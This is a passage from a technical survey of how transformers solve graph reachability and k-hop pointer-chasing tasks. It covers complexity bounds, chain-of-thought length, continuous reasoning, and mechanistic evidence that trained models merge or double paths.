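Svete and colleagues show that this characterisation hardly depends on the details of the model. With polynomial padding and numbers of at least log N bits, neither extra width nor extra precision adds power. If each number has only a constant number of bits but the width is of order log N, the class shrinks to ACᵏ, whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Connectivity remains solvable with logarithmic looping because path doubling needs only "and" and "or". But a model with such low precision cannot do the divisions that give each token its coordinates, so the position encodings must supply the coordinates. Giving every layer its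 own weights instead of looping makes no difference, provided a machine with logarithmic memory can generate the weights. It is not known whether greater width or precision could replace the padding.

### Written chains of thought

In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them before it answers. Each token takes another forward pass, so log N tokens give a model with d layers about d log N layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with O(log N) intermediate tokens still cannot solve anything outside TC0, even though its number of sequential layers grows like that of a transformer with logarithmic depth.

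A token written in a chain of thought carries very little information. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 17 bits per token, so ten tokens carry 170 bits. One round of path doubling on 1,000 vertices can update a million bits, one for each pair of vertices. Later passes can read the vectors computed for earlier tokens but cannot change them. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the written token.

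The proof uses a circuit that tries all possible chains at once. With a vocabulary of V symbols, there are V^(c log₂ N) = N^(c log₂ V) chains of c log₂ N tokens, which is polynomial in N. For each chain, the circuit simulates the transformer at every position in parallel and checks whether the transformer would have written the next token in the chain. Only one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs its answer. With 17 bits per token and c = 1, there are N¹⁷ chains, so the method is impractical as an algorithm. The proof doesn't work for chains whose length grows faster than log N, because their number is no longer polynomial.

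Longer chains let a transformer solve harder problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. A linear number of tokens is enough for the A5 task, since the model can write down the running product after every permutation. A quadratic number is enough for directed connectivity, and with polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. If NC differs from P, polynomially long chains can therefore solve problems that padded loops with depth (log N)ᵏ cannot.

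"Quadratic" here refers to the length of the input. Later papers often cite the result as n² tokens for n vertices, which is a stronger claim when the input is a long list of edges. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) does give a procedure with order n² steps for n vertices, in an abstract model that limits how much information each step can read. The procedure visits one vertex at a time and takes n steps to record which vertices that vertex has an edge to. For 1,000 vertices, this can take about a million tokens.

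It is unclear how much shorter the chain could be. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal for a lower bound of order n², but they proved only that a quadratic chain is enough. Their 2023 paper also shows that a machine with memory of order t + log N can simulate a chain of t tokens. This result does not rule out solving connectivity with a chain of log² N tokens, because Savitch's algorithm solves connectivity with memory of order log² N.

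*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every attention head copies the value of a single token, the chain of thought for tasks such as parity and reachability must grow at least linearly with the input. The proof fixes part of the input so that each vector depends on only a constant number of the remaining positions. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more positions determines every written token and hence the answer. This is impossible for these tasks, because most of the input is still free and can change the answer. A written breadth-first search takes on the order of |E| log |V| tokens for a graph with |E| edges and |V| vertices, which is within a logarithmic factor of the bound. The proof does not cover heads that average over many tokens.

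Amiri and colleagues also trained models on parity with up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain of thought contained the running parity at every position, or at every second or third position. Blank tokens helped much less, even when they outnumbered the input bits. Since fixed-depth transformers can compute parity in principle, the written steps evidently helped with learning.

### Passing on a vector instead of a word

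Continuous chain of thought removes the 17-bit limit. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the final vector of the last token back in as the next input at each step, instead of choosing a word.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a transformer with two layers can then solve directed reachability in a number of steps equal to the diameter D. The model receives a start vertex and two candidate targets, exactly one of which is reachable. After c steps, the vector is

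t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of vertices within c hops of the start and u_v is the vector for vertex v. These vertex vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. In the six-vertex graph from the first section, a search from vertex 1 starts with u₁. The next vector is (u₁ + u₂ + u₄)/√3, and the one after that contains vertices 1 to 5 in equal parts.

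The first layer copies the two endpoints of each edge into that edge's token. In the second layer, the current vector attends to all edges that start in V_c and adds their endpoints. The feedforward network then removes components below a threshold, which come from stray attention, and gives the rest equal weight. At the end, the model compares the vector with the two candidates and picks the one the vector contains.

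This is the one-hop search from the first section, with each hop taking a chain-of-thought step instead of a layer. The search cannot double its distance with each step, because a step adds only one vector, which describes the set reachable from the start but not the sets reachable from other vertices. The vertex vectors are perpendicular, so the width must be at least n. That is more width than the padded construction uses, but this method needs no padding.

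Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model of width 768 on three- and four-hop questions from ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. It answered almost all of them correctly. A model of the same size with written steps solved about 75%, and one with 12 layers solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%. The trained vectors resemble those in the theorem but do not weight all reachable vertices equally. In the first step, edges from reachable vertices received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, the model had largely settled on one route. Edges on the correct path received 2.23, while edges from reachable vertices averaged 0.29 and other edges 0.12.

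Training does not always produce such parallel search. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained language models with Coconut. Removing the continuous steps afterward lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The 12-layer GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them, so it must have found the answer in a single forward pass. In a two-layer model they trained from scratch, removing the steps reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

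Width was more useful than depth in these models. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two layers of width 768 reached 96.0%, but one with 12 layers of width 320 reached 72.4%. The narrower model did almost as well without the continuous steps, at 70.0%, so it had barely learned to use them. The vocabulary had 40 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues' construction stores three copies of each token vector, which takes 120 coordinates plus some for positions. A width of 320 should therefore be enough to express the search, so the failure probably comes from training.

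*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) and *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* study how training produces these vectors. The first analyses the training dynamics on the same reachability task. The second starts from an idealised form of gradient descent and derives the conditions that the construction assumes. Both concern the search that advances one hop per step. Looped transformers can also learn this slower method. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a query of N hops needed about N passes through the loop.

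## Following a single chain: the k-hop task

Connectivity is a hard test of whether training finds path doubling, because each vertex in a branching graph may have to store a large set of other vertices. Sanford and colleagues designed an easier test, the k-hop induction-heads task, in which each vertex has at most one outgoing edge and so has to store only one pointer.

### A string as a set of chains

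An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated pairs of tokens. It finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. Such heads are common in trained language models. The k-hop task chains k of these lookups. In a string X₁X₂…X_N, the pointer of position i is

find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ,

or 0 if there is no such j. At every position i, the model has to output the token it reaches by following k pointers from i, or a blank if the chain ends sooner.

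The string "baebcabebdea" ends in an a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6 and a b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b, at position 7. The last b before position 7 is at position 4 and a c follows it, so the two-hop answer is c, at position 5. There is no earlier c, so the chain ends there. Sanford and colleagues give an equivalent in English, in which a text states that John's mother is Helen and that Helen is a doctor, and the question is what John's mother does for a living.

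The positions are the vertices of a graph, and the pointers are its edges. No two positions point to the same place, because each pointer leads to the position just after a different earlier occurrence of a letter. Each position also has at most one outgoing pointer, so the chains never branch or merge. The example consists of the chains 11→9→8→4→2, 12→7→5 and 6→3, plus the isolated positions 1 and 10. Following a chain is graph connectivity with at most one outgoing edge per vertex, except that the answer is the letter k hops along instead of yes or no.

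The pointers never lead to the right, so a causal mask doesn't block them. However, the input does not list the pointers, so the model has to find each one by comparing letters.

### Reading the pointer's pointer

Sanford and colleagues state that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the task with one causal attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with N or k. In the first layer, every position copies the letter before it. In the second, position i attends to the last position whose copied letter equals Xᵢ. That position is find(i), and position i stores the number find(i) and the letter at that position.

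Every later layer performs one round of pointer jumping, in which each position reads from the position it points to. After layer ℓ, each pointer therefore covers 2^(ℓ−2) hops. The table shows the pointers along the longest chain in the example.

| Position | Letter | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | e | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | b | 8 | 4 | none |
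| 8 | e | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | b | 2 | none | none |
| 2 | a | none | none | none |

If k is not a power of two, each position also needs an answer pointer, which initially points to the position itself. In the layer that reads 2ʲ hops away, each position replaces its answer pointer with the one stored at the position it reads, but only if the 2ʲ digit of k in binary is 1. Each replacement moves the pointer 2ʲ hops further along the chain.

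For k = 3, which is 1 + 2, position 11 reads position 9 in the third layer and copies that position's answer pointer, which still points to 9. In the fourth layer, position 11 reads position 8, whose answer pointer now points to 4. The answer is therefore the b at position 4, three hops from 11.

This takes four layers, but the formula gives only three for k = 3. The published proof mistakenly handles the digit worth 2ʲ in a layer that reads only half that distance, so for k = 3 its construction would return the letter two hops away. The formula holds for powers of two, which don't need the answer pointer. For other values of k, the method needs one more layer, so the general count is ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2. The depth is still logarithmic, but the difference is visible in the experiments.

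The lookup in the second layer also needs a small repair. Each key is a point on a circle, and its angle encodes both a letter and a position. The nearest matching position should get the highest score, but in the published version the arcs for neighbouring letters touch. So if we number the letters alphabetically, position 12 of the example would read position 2, which follows a b, instead of position 7, which follows an a. Doubling the spacing between letters fixes this.

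If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, depth of order log k is also necessary when k grows as a power of N up to √N and the width times the number of heads is at most of order k^(1−ε), for a constant ε > 0. The limit is √N because pointers only lead left, so the proof has to repeat the whole list of edges k/2 times to turn a cycle into a string, which takes about 4.5k² tokens.

Even a single hop needs two layers in practice. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a single attention layer with k heads cannot solve the (k + 1)-hop task, because it could then compute the parity of k + 1 bits, which it cannot do.

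Doubling also requires the pointers to be fixed before the query arrives. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves its unconditional lower bound using a task in which each step also depends on a part of the query, which comes last. With a causal mask, earlier positions cannot attend to the query, so they cannot combine steps in advance.

### Twice as many hops with each layer

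Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 6 layers and about 400,000 to 4.8 million parameters. Each 100-token input contained the number k, drawn at random from 0 to 16, and a random string of 99 letters from a four-letter alphabet. No letter appeared twice in a row, since a repeated letter would point to itself. Each model trained on a laptop for 100,000 steps, with 32 new strings per step.

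The largest k that a model learned with a small error was 1 with two layers, 2 with three, 4 with four, 8 with five and 16 with six. No k above 16 was tested, so the limit of the six-layer model is unknown. The results fit a threshold of ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers better than the ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 that Sanford and colleagues give. Their formula would make three layers enough for three hops, but the three-layer model's error was below 1% for one and two hops and rose rapidly beyond that.

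The experiment was small enough to allow other explanations. The smaller models had a width of 128, more than the number of tokens, so a single token's vector could hold the whole string. Sanford and colleagues chose this width to make training easier. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer but required far more parameters. A wide model with four layers had 3.2 million, compared with 1.0 million for a narrow one with five.

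The hops were also short. With four letters and no immediate repeats, a letter recurs after four positions on average, so each hop goes back three positions on average and 16 hops cover about 48 positions. A model can do some of these lookups from nearby letters without doubling.

### Where the attention heads read

The attention weights, which show where each head reads, give stronger evidence for doubling. In the construction, the heads in layers 2 to 6 read from positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. Sanford and colleagues inspected the narrow six-layer model on one string with k = 16. They found a head in the first layer that read the previous token, and heads in layers 2 to 6 that mostly read from positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away.

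If each position contains its pointers up to four hops away by the end of layer 4, a layer 5 head that reads from a position three hops away extends this to only seven hops. That head alone cannot provide layer 6 with the position eight hops away. Another of the four heads in layer 5 may supply the missing hop, or the model may infer it from nearby letters.

Sanford and colleagues computed a score for each head and each number of hops j, averaged over ten strings. The score is 1 only if the head always puts all its attention weight on the position j hops away. In the four-layer model with k = 4, the best-matching heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 attended to positions 1, 1 and 2 hops away, as in the construction. With k = 16, the same model had an error of 61% (guessing would give about 75%), and no head after the second layer clearly matched any number of hops.

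One head in the last layer of the six-layer model read 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away, depending on k. The trained model seems to adjust the length of its last jump, whereas the construction always reads at the same distances and uses the digits of k to choose which result to keep.

Given these patterns, the successful models probably double their reach, at least roughly. Sanford and colleagues call the evidence from the single string "not conclusive". Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what it copies or whether the answer depends on the copied information. Testing that dependence would require changing a stored pointer and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

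Training can also produce methods other than doubling. With 1,000 training strings, the models overfitted, but the six-layer model did much better on three hops than the four-layer one. The six-layer model's heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each read one hop away, so it probably followed the chain one step at a time. With 3,000 strings, the models did nearly as well as with unlimited data.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) also found that models trained on two-hop questions used a different mechanism from the one in the construction. The method a model learns may depend partly on chance. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied simplified, attention-only transformers on a family of tasks that includes k-hop. When several circuits could solve a task, the random initial weights determined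 which one emerged, and small changes to those weights could lead to a different circuit.

### Architectures that lose the advantage

A recurrent network reads the string from left to right, opposite to the direction of the chain. When it reads the part of the string that contains the last hop, it hasn't yet computed which letter to look up there. It must either store that whole part in its state or do the lookup in the next layer, which reads the string again. On the hardest strings, each layer therefore adds only one hop.

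Sanford and colleagues prove this using a known result on pointer chasing. In that problem, k people each hold one link of a chain and take turns writing on a shared board, in the wrong order for following the chain. They need either k rounds or messages of order N/k⁶ bits. A recurrent network with fewer than k layers would let them finish in fewer than k rounds, with each person passing on the network's state. The network therefore needs at least k layers or a state of order N/k⁶ bits. The same bound applies to state-space models such as Mamba, which run as recurrent networks when they generate text.

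The same argument covers three kinds of transformer:

- Kernel attention, as in Performer, replaces the comparison of all pairs of tokens with a summary of fixed size that all queries share. With fewer than k layers, the summary has to be nearly as large as the input when k is small.
- Sliding-window attention, as in Longformer, lets a token read only its neighbours and a few evenly spaced global tokens. With fewer than k layers and a small width, the windows must be very large or the global tokens very numerous.
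- A one-layer transformer with a chain of thought needs at least k written tokens, unless its width times its heads and bits per number is of order N/k⁶. A number of tokens proportional to k is also enough.

Unlike the lower bound for ordinary transformers, these results don't depend on a conjecture, but they are weak unless k is very small compared with N. For a million tokens, N/k⁶ is about 1,400 for three hops and only 1 for ten, so at ten hops the theorem no longer rules out anything of practical interest.

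The approximate attention in *Fast attention mechanisms* searches for the keys nearest to each token's query, which takes less computation than standard attention. It still solves k-hop in depth of order log k.

### Whether gradient descent finds the solution

The models of Sanford and colleagues trained on all values of k from 0 to 16 at once, so they saw many easy examples. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved that such examples can be essential. In their task, the input consists of k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of N objects and a starting object x, and the answer is

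σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)).

The permutations π₁, …, πₖ are the same in every example but do not appear in the input, so the model has to learn them. In a question about John's football team, the σ steps would be facts in the text and the π steps would be general knowledge, such as that a quarterback plays football. If k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can express the task by doubling.

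If all training examples have the full k steps, learning is extremely slow. The accuracy above chance is proportional to a product of k factors, one for how well the model knows each hidden permutation. While most factors are close to zero, improving one barely changes the accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs either exponentially many queries in k or exponentially high precision in those averages. Yet about kN log N examples contain enough information to determine the answer.

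Training no longer takes exponential resources when the data include easier examples. Wang and colleagues start with one step, then move to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each stage trains one more layer to combine the previous layer's results. Training on all these lengths together also works, because the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer has uniform attention and its output carries no signal, so later layers receive no gradient until it is trained.

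The proof covers an easier case than ordinary training. It fixes the value matrices to those of the construction and assumes one very large gradient step per layer and a width of kN(3 + log₂ k), which is 560 for k = 16 steps and N = 5 objects. Starting from zero, the value matrices would receive no gradient, so the theorem does not show how a model learns them. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on four-step problems. It learned the task from 100,000 examples when they were a mix of one, two and four steps, but failed when every example had four.

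Using the same weights in every layer does not prevent a model from learning the task. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, show that one layer looped ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 times can express k-hop, a result that builds on Sanford and colleagues' theorem. They trained models of width 128 on strings of 256 letters, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | 16 hops | 32 hops |
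|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| 2 layers | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| 3 layers | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| 6 layers | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 1 layer, looped 6 times | 99.9 | 99.5 |

The looped layer matched six separate layers while using about a sixth of the parameters. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) also found, in a single training run with 32 hops, that looped models did clearly better than shallow ones.

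These accuracies are poor evidence of doubling, though. Three layers of doubling cover only two hops, yet the three-layer model solved 97.2% of the 16-hop problems. Even a one-layer model reached 49% on 32 hops, where guessing gives 25%. The strings are generated by planting a chain and then filling in the remaining letters, which probably leaves clues to the answer.

Other models learn to look up one fact after another. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. The depth probably grew linearly because these models had to recall the facts from their weights, so they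 had no input tokens at which to store and combine pointers in advance.

Including easy examples in training is not always enough for a model to learn the task, even when the chain is in the input. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a standard transformer trained on up to eight hops had an accuracy near zero at four. Adding Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours, raised the accuracy at eight hops to more than 50%. Canon layers can copy the previous letter, as the construction's first layer does. If each layer doubles the number of hops a model can follow, saving that layer would at most double the number of hops, so it cannot explain the largest gains in the paper, which were fourfold.

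Models seem to learn the skill slowly from ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on a question that requires following one link to a person and then finding that person's birth year in the text. Most models scored close to chance. When the text contained nothing else, only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens scored more than five percentage points away from the 33.3% expected by chance.

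## Exponential path-merging found in trained transformers

In the k-hop task, each position has at most one pointer to follow. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on branching graphs, where a token may have to store a set of vertices, and traced how the models reached their answers. They found that their best model produced almost every answer using the same kind of attention step, which they call a path-merge operation. It unites the sets of reachable vertices stored at two tokens. If every merge joins the largest sets available, the result is path doubling, and the distance covered grows exponentially with the number of layers.

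### The task and its look-ahead

Each input is a directed acyclic graph (one with no path from a vertex back to itself) with a start vertex and a goal vertex. A path from the start to the goal always exists, and the model must name the next vertex on it. This still requires solving reachability, because the model must find a neighbour of the start that leads to the goal.

The length of the path is a poor measure of how hard this choice is. In the earlier example of a nine-vertex path with a dead-end branch 3→10→11, vertex 9 is six hops from vertex 3. But a traveller at 3 only has to look two hops ahead to see that the branch through 10 ends without reaching 9, which leaves 4 as the only option. Saparov and colleagues therefore define

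look-ahead = min( |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| ),

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other vertex with P, and the bars count hops. A search can stop as soon as it has found the goal or all the wrong paths have ended. In the example, |P| is 6 and the only wrong path has two hops, so the look-ahead is 2.

### Three kinds of training graphs

Saparov and colleagues generated their training graphs in three ways:

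- Naive graphs are random. The vertices stand in a line, and each gets between one and four parents from the vertices before it, most often one. The start and the goal are random too. In most of these graphs the look-ahead is only 1 or 2, and with 41 vertices it practically never exceeds 6.
- Star graphs have the start at the centre and several chains of equal length leading outwards. The goal is at the end of one of them.
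- Balanced graphs begin with a look-ahead, drawn uniformly from all the values that fit. The generator builds a chain of that many hops from the start to the goal and attaches other branches to the start that are at least as long, so the model can't rule them out early. It then adds a chain that leads into the start and extra vertices with up to three parents and three children each. Without these additions, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one, which a model could exploit.

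In all three cases, the generator shuffles the vertex numbers at the end so that they give nothing away.

The transformer had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. Its 128-token input had room for 41 edges, at three tokens each, and a five-token question. Each token's vector has a separate coordinate for every possible symbol and every position, which takes at least 41 + 128 = 169 coordinates, so the hidden dimension of 16 given in the paper cannot be the vector's width. A token therefore had enough room for one bit per vertex, and the experiment does not show whether training finds path merging when width is scarce.

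Each model trained on 883 million examples, generated during training. An answer counted as correct if it was on any path to the goal.

The model trained on naive graphs answered 99% of new naive graphs correctly. On balanced graphs, its accuracy was 93% at a look-ahead of 4 but only 26% at 5, although its training data included look-aheads of 5. At look-aheads of 5 or more, it did no better than guessing among the branches at the start. A graph of 41 vertices has room for up to seven wrong branches at a look-ahead of 5, and a random choice is right about a quarter of the time. At 14 or more, it has room for only one wrong branch, and the model's accuracy was about 50%.

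The model trained on stars reached at least 92% at every look-ahead on balanced graphs, but only 65% on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs reached at least 96% on all three kinds. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* finds a similar sensitivity to the diameter of the training graphs.

### Reconstructing the computation

High accuracy does not reveal the method a model uses. Saparov and colleagues therefore reconstructed the computation separately for each input, in five steps:

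1. They run the model on the input and record all its vectors, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, they change each of the final token's attention weights, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, they mark that attention step as important. Raising a weight is a useful test because some heads attend to every token except one, and convey information through the exception.
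3. They make the same changes in the earlier layers. A step is important there if changing it lowers the score of the answer by more than 0.4, or if it clearly alters an important attention weight in the last layer.
4. For each important step, they look for the reason why one token attends to the other. They replace one vertex number with an unused one, or delete the position code of one token, while holding the attention weights of earlier layers fixed. They then multiply the changed query by the original key, and the original query by the changed key. If one of these products differs enough from the original, the vector they changed contains that vertex number or position, and the attention step depends on it.
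5. They assemble the steps from the first layer upwards. At first, each token contains only its own symbol and position. A step enters the reconstruction only if both tokens already contain everything it depends on. At the end, they remove all steps that do not lead to the output.

They keep from the result only path-merge operations and steps that copy from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They count an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of path-merge operations leads from that vertex's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer.

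The method requires many forward passes. A single input has 6 × 128² = 98,304 attention weights, and the number of passes is proportional to this count times the number of vertex numbers and positions tested. This is manageable for a model with six layers and 128 tokens, but not for a large language model.

### One merge, step by step

Suppose two layers have run on the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9. The token for vertex 1 stores the set {1, 2, 3}, and the token for vertex 3 stores {3, 4, 5}. In the third layer, the query from vertex 1 matches the key from vertex 3 because both sets contain 3. The head copies vertex 3's set to the token for vertex 1, which now stores {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

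The reconstruction detects the merge in the third layer by replacing the number 3. Replacing it in only the query or only the key weakens the match between them, while replacing the number 8 in either has no effect. Both vectors must therefore contain vertex 3, and the head must use it to find the match. Saparov and colleagues also count merges in which the head finds the other token by its position in the input.

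A model can also work backwards, with each token storing the vertices that lead to it. To find which direction their models used, Saparov and colleagues counted the merges between vertices on the correct path in 100 graphs with a look-ahead of 9. In the model trained on all balanced graphs, vertices mostly copied from the vertex one hop before them in layers 1 and 2, two hops before in layer 3, and four hops before in layer 4. These four jumps cover eight hops, the distance from the goal back to the correct next vertex. Sanford and colleagues' k-hop construction reads at the same distances.

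This is the most direct evidence of doubling in the study. A second model, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, was less regular. Most of its merges ran backwards in layers 1 and 4 but forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random initial weights, though the two models also had different training data.

### How many inputs the merges explain

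Saparov and colleagues ran the reconstruction for each model on 2,000 new inputs. These were 100 naive graphs, plus 100 balanced graphs at each look-ahead from 1 to 19. For the model trained on balanced graphs, the method explained 1,927 inputs (96%), and at least 92% at every look-ahead. For an untrained model with random weights, it explained only ten, all naive graphs or graphs with a look-ahead of 1.

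The table compares these results with the models' accuracy on balanced graphs, for a selection of look-aheads. All figures are percentages.

| Look-ahead | Trained on naive graphs: correct | Explained | Trained on balanced graphs: correct | Explained | Trained on balanced graphs up to 12: correct | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 76 |
| 4 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
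| 5 | 26 | 88 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| 9 | 36 | 59 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
| 12 | 40 | 59 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| 14 | 51 | 44 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| 16 | 50 | 45 | 99 | 98 | 67 | 92 |
| 19 | 52 | 67 | 98 | 92 | 50 | 84 |

The results for the untrained model show that such series of merges rarely arise by chance. But the table also shows that a model can merge paths and still give the wrong answer. At a look-ahead of 5, the method explained 88% of inputs for the model trained on naive graphs, although that model got only 26% right. It must therefore have been wrong on at least about 70% of the inputs counted as explained. Similarly, at a look-ahead of 19, the method explained 84% of inputs for the model trained on look-aheads up to 12, although that model was guessing.

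One possible reason is that the criterion considers only the correct path. A model could meet the criterion at every vertex on both the correct path and the wrong branches, yet still lack information at the final token about which branch contains the goal. For the same reason, the percentages do not establish that the model keeps a complete reachable set for every vertex, as path doubling does. Saparov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the results are consistent with it.

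The opposite mismatch occurs at a look-ahead of 1, where the model trained on look-aheads up to 12 answered every question correctly but the method explained only 76% of the inputs. The model probably solved some of the others without path merging, since so short a search hardly needs it. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside path merging on some inputs.

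The five steps change attention weights and input features but never directly edit the set stored at a token. A stricter test would change that set at one token halfway through the network and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Merges that fall short of doubling

Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. If the token for vertex 1 stores {1, 2}, and two tokens for vertex 2 store {2, 3} and {2}, then copying {2, 3} into the token for vertex 1 is a maximal merge. Copying {2} would add nothing. In the model trained on balanced graphs, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the look-ahead, so the model merges paths but does not always double their length.

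They say training would not enforce doubling because the model has more layers than it needs and the look-aheads are not powers of two. With jumps of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, five layers cover 16 hops and six cover 32. A look-ahead of 20, the longest that fits in the input, therefore needs the sixth layer but not its full range. Shorter look-aheads leave more slack, so the model can make more small merges. The results fit this explanation, since the share of maximal merges was lowest at look-aheads of 2 to 4 and highest at 19.

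Incomplete doubling may also explain why the model trained on look-aheads up to 12 did not generalise far. Its accuracy was 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17, which is close to guessing. A model that always doubled would have handled every look-ahead that fits in the input, but this one seems to have learned merges that cover only slightly more than 12 hops. This is an interpretation, because Saparov and colleagues did not force the model to make larger merges and check whether its accuracy improved.

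The reconstructions also cover only graphs of up to 41 vertices. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew towards 50 vertices, and models with up to 60 million parameters did not learn the task more reliably than one with 0.9 million.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Earlier in 2024, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a slower form of path merging in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. Their model took a binary tree with 16 vertices and had to write out the path from the root to a given leaf. It also had six layers with one head each, but used a causal mask and a width of 128. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of new ones.

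The model starts from the leaf because every vertex except the root has exactly one parent, whereas going down the tree involves choices. Its first layer copies the parent in each edge to the child's token, and copies the goal to the final token. In each later layer, the head at the final token finds the edge leading into the vertex it added last, and adds that edge's parent. Six layers can therefore climb five levels.

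To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. If the head's output depends only on that vertex, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five hops, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

Paths in these trees can have up to 15 hops. For longer paths, the model uses other tokens, such as commas or tokens whose information it has already copied elsewhere, as working memory. It uses these "register tokens" to climb from other vertices in the tree at the same time. Suppose the final token holds the path B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register token holds A→E→B. Both paths include B, so the final token can copy the register token's path and obtain A→E→B→C→G.

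A simple classifier trained on the register tokens' vectors after layer 4 recovered the predicted stretches with an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that are reported.) Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced these vectors with vectors from another tree. The swap made no difference on paths of up to four hops, very little at five, and a clear difference on longer paths. It is more direct evidence than the reconstructions because it changes the stored paths themselves.

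In the first four layers, however, the distance covered grows by at most one hop per layer rather than doubling. By the end of layer 4, a token can hold a stretch of three hops. Only the last two layers join longer stretches. If each adds one more three-hop stretch, the model covers about nine hops, compared with 32 for six layers of doubling.

When even this is not enough, the model relies on a heuristic. It raises the scores of the current vertex's non-leaf children, since a leaf other than the goal must be a dead end. This works well in trees with long paths, because they have few side branches. The model's high accuracy on such trees is therefore not due to path merging alone.

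The causal mask may be one reason this model does not double path lengths, because it keeps the tokens from all extending their paths at once. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this. Their detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they trained the model on shuffled lists.

### Later studies

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the tree experiment and corrected several problems. The original code measured accuracy per token instead of per path, and the tree generator had a statistical bias that a model could exploit. They also removed an encoding that gave each vertex one token as a parent and another as a child. Their model still found the complete path in 99.9% of trees, and they confirmed the original findings. But they point out that Brinkmann and colleagues did not explain exactly which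 circuit joins the stretches.

They also trained a two-layer model without feedforward networks. It reached only 54% when it had to write the path from the root to the leaf, but 99.7% when it could write it from the leaf to the root. Writing from the leaf to the root requires only one lookup per token, so the model never has to merge paths within a forward pass.

Nobody appears to have independently repeated Saparov and colleagues' reconstruction on general graphs. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, studied 12-layer models on star graphs. The models learned the task when given enough examples and a training objective that also covered the graph description. Some researchers had doubted that language models with a causal mask could learn it. The models' accuracy rose in two jumps, separated by a long plateau.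 Trainin and colleagues attribute the first jump to learning single hops and the second to combining them.

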